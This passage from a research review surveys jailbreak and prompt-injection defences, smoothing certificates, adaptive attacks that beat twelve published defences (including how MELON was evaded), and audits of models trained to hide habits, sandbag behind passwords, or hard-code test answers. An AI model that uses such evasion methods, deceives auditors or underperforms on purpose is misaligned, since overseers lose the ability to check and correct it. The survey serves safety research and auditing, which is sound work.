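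The cost rises steeply when the attacker can put tokens anywhere. For a prompt of 100 tokens, including up to twenty from the attacker:

| Where the attacker can add tokens | Versions to check |
|---|---|
| At the end | 21 |
| In one block anywhere | About 2,000 |
| Scattered anywhere | More than $5\times10^{20}$ |

Kumar and colleagues also offer faster versions that check only some of the possibilities, but these lose the guarantee. None of the versions covers rewording, such as Angell and colleagues' paraphrases, because rewording replaces the words of a request instead of adding tokens to a prompt that the filter already recognises.

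Another approach, randomised smoothing, adds random noise to many copies of an image, classifies each copy and takes the majority answer. If the majority is large enough, no sufficiently small change to the image can reverse it. *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026) notes that this kind of noise has no direct equivalent for text, because a token can't be changed slightly.

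SmoothLLM, an early version for text, changes random characters in $N$ copies of a prompt and goes with the majority of the responses. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) gives the formal certificate. If each altered copy has a probability $a$ of not producing a jailbreak, the defence succeeds with probability

$$\sum_{t=\lceil N/2\rceil}^{N}\binom{N}{t}a^t(1-a)^{N-t}$$

With 11 copies, this is 98.8% for $a=0.8$ but only 25% for $a=0.4$, so voting makes the defence worse when most copies still produce a jailbreak.

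To calculate $a$, the certificate assumes that an adversarial suffix always stops working once at least $k$ of its characters change. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) found that this rarely holds, because success rates fall gradually rather than dropping to zero as more characters change. The paper therefore allows a suffix to survive $k$ or more changes with a probability of up to $\varepsilon$. If 80% of copies have enough changes and $\varepsilon$ is 10%, $a$ falls from 0.8 to 0.72, and the guarantee for 11 copies falls from 98.8% to 94.2%. The new guarantee is more realistic, but $\varepsilon$ comes from tests of known attacks. An attacker could search for a suffix that survives changes better than those did, and the guarantee wouldn't cover it.

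A stronger kind of certificate needs no assumption about how fragile the attack is. Suppose a program makes many copies of a prompt and, in each copy, keeps each token with a probability of 10% and hides the rest. If an attacker alters three tokens, 72.9% of copies ($0.9^3$) contain none of them, so the attack can't affect those copies. In the worst case, it reverses the result on the other 27.1%. If the model refused 95% of copies before the attack, it will still refuse at least 67.9%, which is a majority. With ten altered tokens, the guaranteed share falls to about 30%, so a majority is no longer guaranteed and the certificate is lost. It is also hard for the model to recognise a harmful request from a tenth of its words while still answering harmless ones.

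*Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (2025) gives a general way to calculate this worst case for any smoothing defence. It treats the calculation as a knapsack problem, where the goal is to fit the most value into a bag of limited size. Here, the calculation finds how an attacker with a limited number of changes could most reduce the chance of a safe response. When the paper applies this to language models, it counts a response as safe if the model doesn't output "sure". That word is a convenient sign that the model has agreed to a request, but a model can give a harmful answer without it.

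In May 2026, *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing* added a theoretical analysis that applies to smoothing defences in general, and a defence that works on closed models through prompts alone. The certificates of 2025 and 2026 make more realistic assumptions and apply to more systems, but they still cover only limited changes to a prompt. They also apply to the filter or voting procedure, not to what the model has learned, so they offer no protection when someone who has the weights runs the model without that filter or procedure.

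## Internal search compared with outside red teams

Certificates cover so few attacks that developers and auditors still judge most safety training by trying to break it. They can attack the model from outside, using people and programs that only send prompts, or they can use its internals. Few studies have tried both on the same targets, and a prominent recent comparison of attack methods includes only one result from a gradient-based attack.

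### Twelve defences and four kinds of attack

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) re-tested twelve published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero, but their tests used fixed collections of old attacks or standard search programs not adapted to the defence. Nasr and colleagues, who include researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, adapted their attacks to each defence and ran them with plenty of computing power.

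Some of the defences add instructions to the prompt, some retrain the model on known attacks, and some put a filter around it. Two others give the system a hidden test that an injected instruction should disturb.

The team used GCG for the gradient attack. In the reinforcement-learning attack, a language model proposed an attack, received the reply and a score, and tried again, up to five times, while training made it better at proposing attacks. In the search attack, a language model repeatedly rewrote promising attempts from a pool of earlier ones. Finally, more than 500 people entered an online contest with $20,000 in prizes. For each defence, the team ran only the attacks it expected to work best.

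| Attack | Target | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient search | RPO, an optimised safety prompt | 96% |
| Reinforcement learning | RPO | 98% |
| Reinforcement learning | Circuit Breakers and StruQ, which retrain the model | 100% on both |
| Search | Eight defences against prompt injection | 71–99% |
| People | Defences against prompt injection | At least one success in every scenario |

The search rates are for agents running on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, except for one defence that is itself a retrained model. The twelfth defence, Data Sentinel, needed a different measure. Reinforcement learning against it got the model to do the attacker's task instead of the user's with over 80% accuracy.

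Nasr and colleagues call gradient attacks on language models unreliable and recommend attacks that work directly on text. Their experience may make this sound advice, but their results are a weak test of it, since they ran only one gradient attack and it did almost as well as reinforcement learning. The reinforcement-learning attack also wasn't purely an outside method, because against RPO and Circuit Breakers its score included the probability the target model assigned to a harmful reply, which requires grey-box access.

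The result for Circuit Breakers is a reason not to rely on a single internal test. A Llama 3 model protected by circuit breaking had withstood Jiang and colleagues' small changes to its activations. An auditor who ran only that test would have approved a kind of defence that typed prompts can defeat completely, although the two studies may not have used the same model.

Knowing how a defence works can help even an attacker who doesn't have the model's weights. MELON runs an agent twice, the second time with the user's request replaced by a harmless one, and raises an alarm if the agent takes the same actions both times. On Llama 3.3 70B, the search beat MELON 76% of the time without a description of how it works and 95% of the time with a full description.

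The search was less successful on GPT-5 Mini. It succeeded 75% of the time with no defence, and between 47% and 81% of the time with one, depending on the defence. Nasr and colleagues believe a larger search would do better, but they didn't run one.

### People and programs

The study directly compares people with the search attack on 29 scenarios in which an agent handles tasks such as email, travel bookings and workplace chat. At least one person succeeded in every scenario, while the search succeeded in 69% of them with up to 800 queries per scenario. The study doesn't compare people with gradient attacks, because it tested a gradient attack only on RPO, which the human contest didn't include.

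This compares a crowd of people with a single run of the search. Three people attempted all 29 scenarios. The best succeeded in 75% of them, about two scenarios more than the search, and the other two did worse than the search. Nasr and colleagues expect that several independent runs would help the search considerably, since its results varied a lot from run to run.

A crowd can also break a defence that stops nearly every attempt. With MELON protecting one version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, the share of successful submissions fell from 11.1% to 0.4%. If 500 people each made one independent attempt at the lower rate, the chance of at least one success would be about 87%, compared with almost 100% without MELON.

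The contest is therefore good evidence that outside testers can find weaknesses that an automated search misses, but it doesn't show that people would beat a gradient search with full access to the same systems.

### Suffixes made for other models

GCG suffixes found on open models worked well against GPT-3.5 in 2023, but they rarely work on newer models. In June 2026, Hoang and colleagues tried such suffixes on seven newer models, with 520 harmful requests each. The success rate was 0.2% on GPT-5 Chat and DeepSeek V3.2 and zero on the other five, or about two successes in 3,640 attempts.

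Other attacks developed on open models transferred better. AutoDAN, which produces readable prompts, had an average success rate of 11.6%, mostly because it succeeded on 54.2% of requests to DeepSeek. A third method averaged 6.9%. The attacks that needed no model internals ranged from 4.0% to 71.9%, and the paper's own attack reached 83.0%.

The 0.1% measures how well a weakness in one model carries over to another. A suffix exploits details of the model it was made for, and a newer model with different weights may not share them. Developers may also have trained their models to resist such suffixes. Under either explanation, we still don't know what GCG would find if someone ran it directly on GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.6 with access to the gradients. GCG succeeded 96% of the time on RPO, where the attacker had that access, but the underlying model was different.

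Two of the seven models, DeepSeek V3.2 and Alibaba's Qwen3 235B, have public weights, so a team with enough hardware could run the missing comparison on them. For the closed models, the low figure is still useful to a developer worried about outsiders who reuse suffixes, but it doesn't help estimate what a thief with the weights could do or what an auditor with full access would find.

### Audits that used internal tools

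In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) tested whether internal tools help an auditor. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden habits, such as favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions or flattering the user. They also trained the models not to confess. An automated investigator, built on Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, chatted with each model and made ten guesses at its habit. It did this 16 times for each combination of model and tools.

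| Tools added to ordinary chat | Habit found |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Raw text completion, with a helper model writing prompts | 58.0% |
| Having the model write the user's next message, with the helper | 53.2% |
| Choosing how the reply begins, with the helper | 51.6% |
| Any of these three without the helper | 34.5–35.0% |
| Steering the activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

Honesty steering hurt the audits because the steered models often admitted to faults they didn't have, and the investigator followed these false leads. Other internal tools had mixed results. The five white-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the models that were easiest to audit, but lowered it by about four percentage points on models trained harder not to confess.

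These results are evidence against the general claim that internal access improves audits, but they don't settle whether it improves attacks. None of the white-box tools used gradients to search for an input. The investigator also had to work out what was wrong with a model, whereas a red-teamer usually knows which behaviour to look for. The "black-box" tools that did best involved writing the start of the model's reply or removing the chat format, which many hosted services don't allow.

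The investigator's skill also limited the results. When Sheshadri and colleagues gave it a text completion tool without the helper, it did not use the tool at all in two thirds of runs. In another case, a sparse autoencoder correctly pointed to competitive programming, but the investigator asked general coding questions and missed the target model's habit of faking solutions by hard-coding the answers to test cases.

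People had similar trouble in a game run by the UK AI Security Institute, the research group FAR.AI and Anthropic, described in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025). One team made five models, two of which hid some of their abilities unless the prompt contained a password. A second team had 160 person-hours to find those two, using prompts and probes on the activations. It judged one of the five models correctly and wrongly flagged all three that hid nothing. After another 80 person-hours, in which it could also fine-tune the models, it judged two correctly, the same score it would have got by flagging all five.

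Fine-tuning on a single correct answer from the relevant test fully restored the hidden ability in both models, which no amount of prompting had done. It sometimes improved the honest models too, so it was a poor way to tell the two groups apart. A tester who wants to know how dangerous a model could become needs the restored score but doesn't need to know whether the model was hiding anything. However, abilities locked behind a password may be unusually easy to restore.

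Guan, Chen and Pan (2026), in *When Do Model Internals Help?*, tested the value of internals for defence by comparing steering with DPO, which trains a model to prefer safe replies over unsafe ones. On one well-known jailbreak, DPO cut the average success rate across three models from 41.1% to 2.7%, while the best steering method cut it to 30.8%. Text monitors also detected harmful replies more accurately than probes on the activations, though the probes took much less compute to run. DPO and probes worked well together. After harmless fine-tuning had weakened a DPO-trained model, blocking the replies that a probe flagged cut jailbreak success from 50.0% to 4.2%.

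This evidence bears only indirectly on red-teaming. A defence has to stop nearly every attack without annoying ordinary users, while a tester needs to find only one attack that works, so internals could be a weak basis for defence and still guide a search well. But together with *AuditBench*, the study is a reason not to assume that a method is better simply because it uses the model's internals.

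### How a standard outside test works

Most published comparisons between models give every model the same prompts. In October 2026, the industry consortium MLCommons released the first full version of a benchmark for such comparisons, described in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026). The organisers send each model 264 harmful requests in eleven categories, first unaltered and then disguised with known jailbreaks. An automated judge scores both sets of answers, and the increase in unsafe answers is called the "resilience gap". The organisers keep the attacks secret so that developers can't train against them.

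Across eight models with public weights, jailbreaks raised the rate of unsafe answers from 11.08% to 18.65%. The increase was largest for the requests that models had refused most reliably. For violent crimes, the unsafe rate rose from 1.56% to 16.67%. Role-play and fixed templates worked best, with a mean unsafe rate of 35.7%, while encodings and small changes to the text stayed between 12.0% and 14.9%. An attacker can choose the methods that work, so a user with a good collection of jailbreaks could get unsafe answers more often than the overall 18.65%.

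Three large models, Gemma 4 31B, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6, gave fewer unsafe answers under attack than without it. They may have refused because they recognised the style of a jailbreak, or failed to understand the disguised request. The judge may also have missed harmful answers in unusual formats. Maple and colleagues can't yet say which explanation is right. Putting harmless requests into the same disguises would help, because a model that refused those too would evidently be reacting to the style.

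The benchmark's judge is a serious weakness. On a set of answers labelled by people, it missed 16.4% of the unsafe ones and flagged 37.9% of the safe ones. At that false-alarm rate, the benchmark would have measured an unsafe rate of at least 37.9% even for a perfectly safe model. Some measured rates were lower, so the judge must have raised false alarms less often on the benchmark's answers, perhaps because more of them were plain refusals. This is good for the benchmark, but it means that nobody can use the published error rates to correct the scores.

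The organisers also try to exclude any model that helped to create or tune the attacks, because the attacks might suit that model too well and make the comparison unfair. (They missed one small Qwen model, and warn that its gap may be too large.) A self-derived attack is deliberately fitted to one model to find that model's worst behaviour. The MLCommons score is meant to rank models fairly, so it uses the same test for all of them. Since all eight models have public weights, other testers could add a gradient search for each model's worst behaviour.

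### The argument over auditors' access

In 2024, Casper and colleagues made the best-known case for giving auditors access to a model's internals. They argue that many black-box attacks are indirect versions of white-box ones. Some send a model thousands of queries to estimate a gradient that a tester with internal access could compute exactly. Internal access also lets an auditor test a model separately from the filters around it, so that a good filter doesn't hide a weak model. Gradient searches can also find strange-looking strings that a person would be very unlikely to think of.

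They pointed out that several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 had come from gradient searches on open models. Hoang and colleagues' results suggest that GCG suffixes no longer transfer this way, so that part of their case is now dated. But if a search on an open model reveals almost nothing about a closed one, there is another reason to give auditors access, because they can only learn what a gradient search would find by running it on the closed model itself.

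The most obvious objection to giving outside auditors deeper access is security. Charnock and colleagues warn that an evaluator could use token probabilities to work out details of a model's design, that records of successful attacks could leak, and that people who test for several companies could carry knowledge from one to another. Developers can reduce these risks by keeping the weights on their own servers and letting auditors run tests through a controlled interface, or by having auditors work on site. Casper and colleagues compare this with nuclear inspection, for which the International Atomic Energy Agency employs more than 300 experts. They add that a company's own staff may be the greater risk, since competitors regularly try to hire them. However, some internal measurements could let an auditor reconstruct the weights, and in 2024 Casper and colleagues considered it an open problem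 to design an interface that was both flexible and secure.

A second objection is the computing and staff time required. Nasr and colleagues estimate that GCG takes 256,000 queries to produce one suffix (500 steps of 512 queries), compared with at most 800 for their search attack on one scenario. Each query in their agent tests involves a whole task, so the difference in computing is smaller than the difference in queries. The developer's staff also have to supervise visitors and build secure interfaces.

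Using inside access also takes expertise, as the two audit studies show. Taylor and colleagues' auditors had probes that correctly indicated deception in one model, but they couldn't tell this signal from the false alarms. A week of access may add little without people who know how to use it.

The last objection is that internal methods look for weaknesses that researchers already know about. For example, fine-tuning alone would have missed the weakness in SEAM. This is fair, but the problem is worse for fixed sets of prompts. Most of the twelve defences that Nasr and colleagues tested had looked nearly perfect against such sets. Running a fresh search on each model reduces the problem, whether or not the search uses internals.

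*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that black-box access should be the minimum for any audit. Black-box tests work on any kind of model, carry less risk, and show what the system would do for a user. The paper also allows for deeper access when an audit question requires it, so it disagrees with Casper and colleagues mainly about how often that happens.

### What outside evaluators get before release

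Developers have full access to their own models, so the security objection applies only to outsiders. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes outsiders' grey-box and white-box access as "currently highly limited" and dependent on the developer's discretion. Its examples of deeper access are pre-release tests of Anthropic's and OpenAI's models by the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute, and pilot projects with the non-profit evaluators METR and Apollo Research.

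The few days that outside evaluators often get are also well short of the 20 business days that the European code of practice treats as appropriate for most evaluations. Charnock and colleagues say that three weeks or less usually leaves no time to design new tests or repeat failed ones. That is a particular problem for internal searches, which testers often have to adapt to each model.

Charnock and colleagues propose three levels of access to make the code's call for "appropriate" access more definite. Black-box access might be enough for a minor update, grey-box access for a large gain in ability, and white-box access for a step change or when the decision to release depends on the result. They count fine-tuning on the evaluator's own data as grey-box, whereas Casper and colleagues had counted fine-tuning as white-box. So an evaluator who reports only "grey-box access" may have fine-tuned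 the model, which is one of the most powerful tampering tests, or may only have read some token probabilities.

Developers can also offer evaluators a "helpful-only" version of a model, without its training to refuse. Evaluators can prompt this version to learn what the model could do if its refusals failed. They could learn much the same thing by removing the refusal direction, but they would need access to the model's weights or activations. To learn how easily the refusals fail, evaluators still have to attack the version that the public will use.
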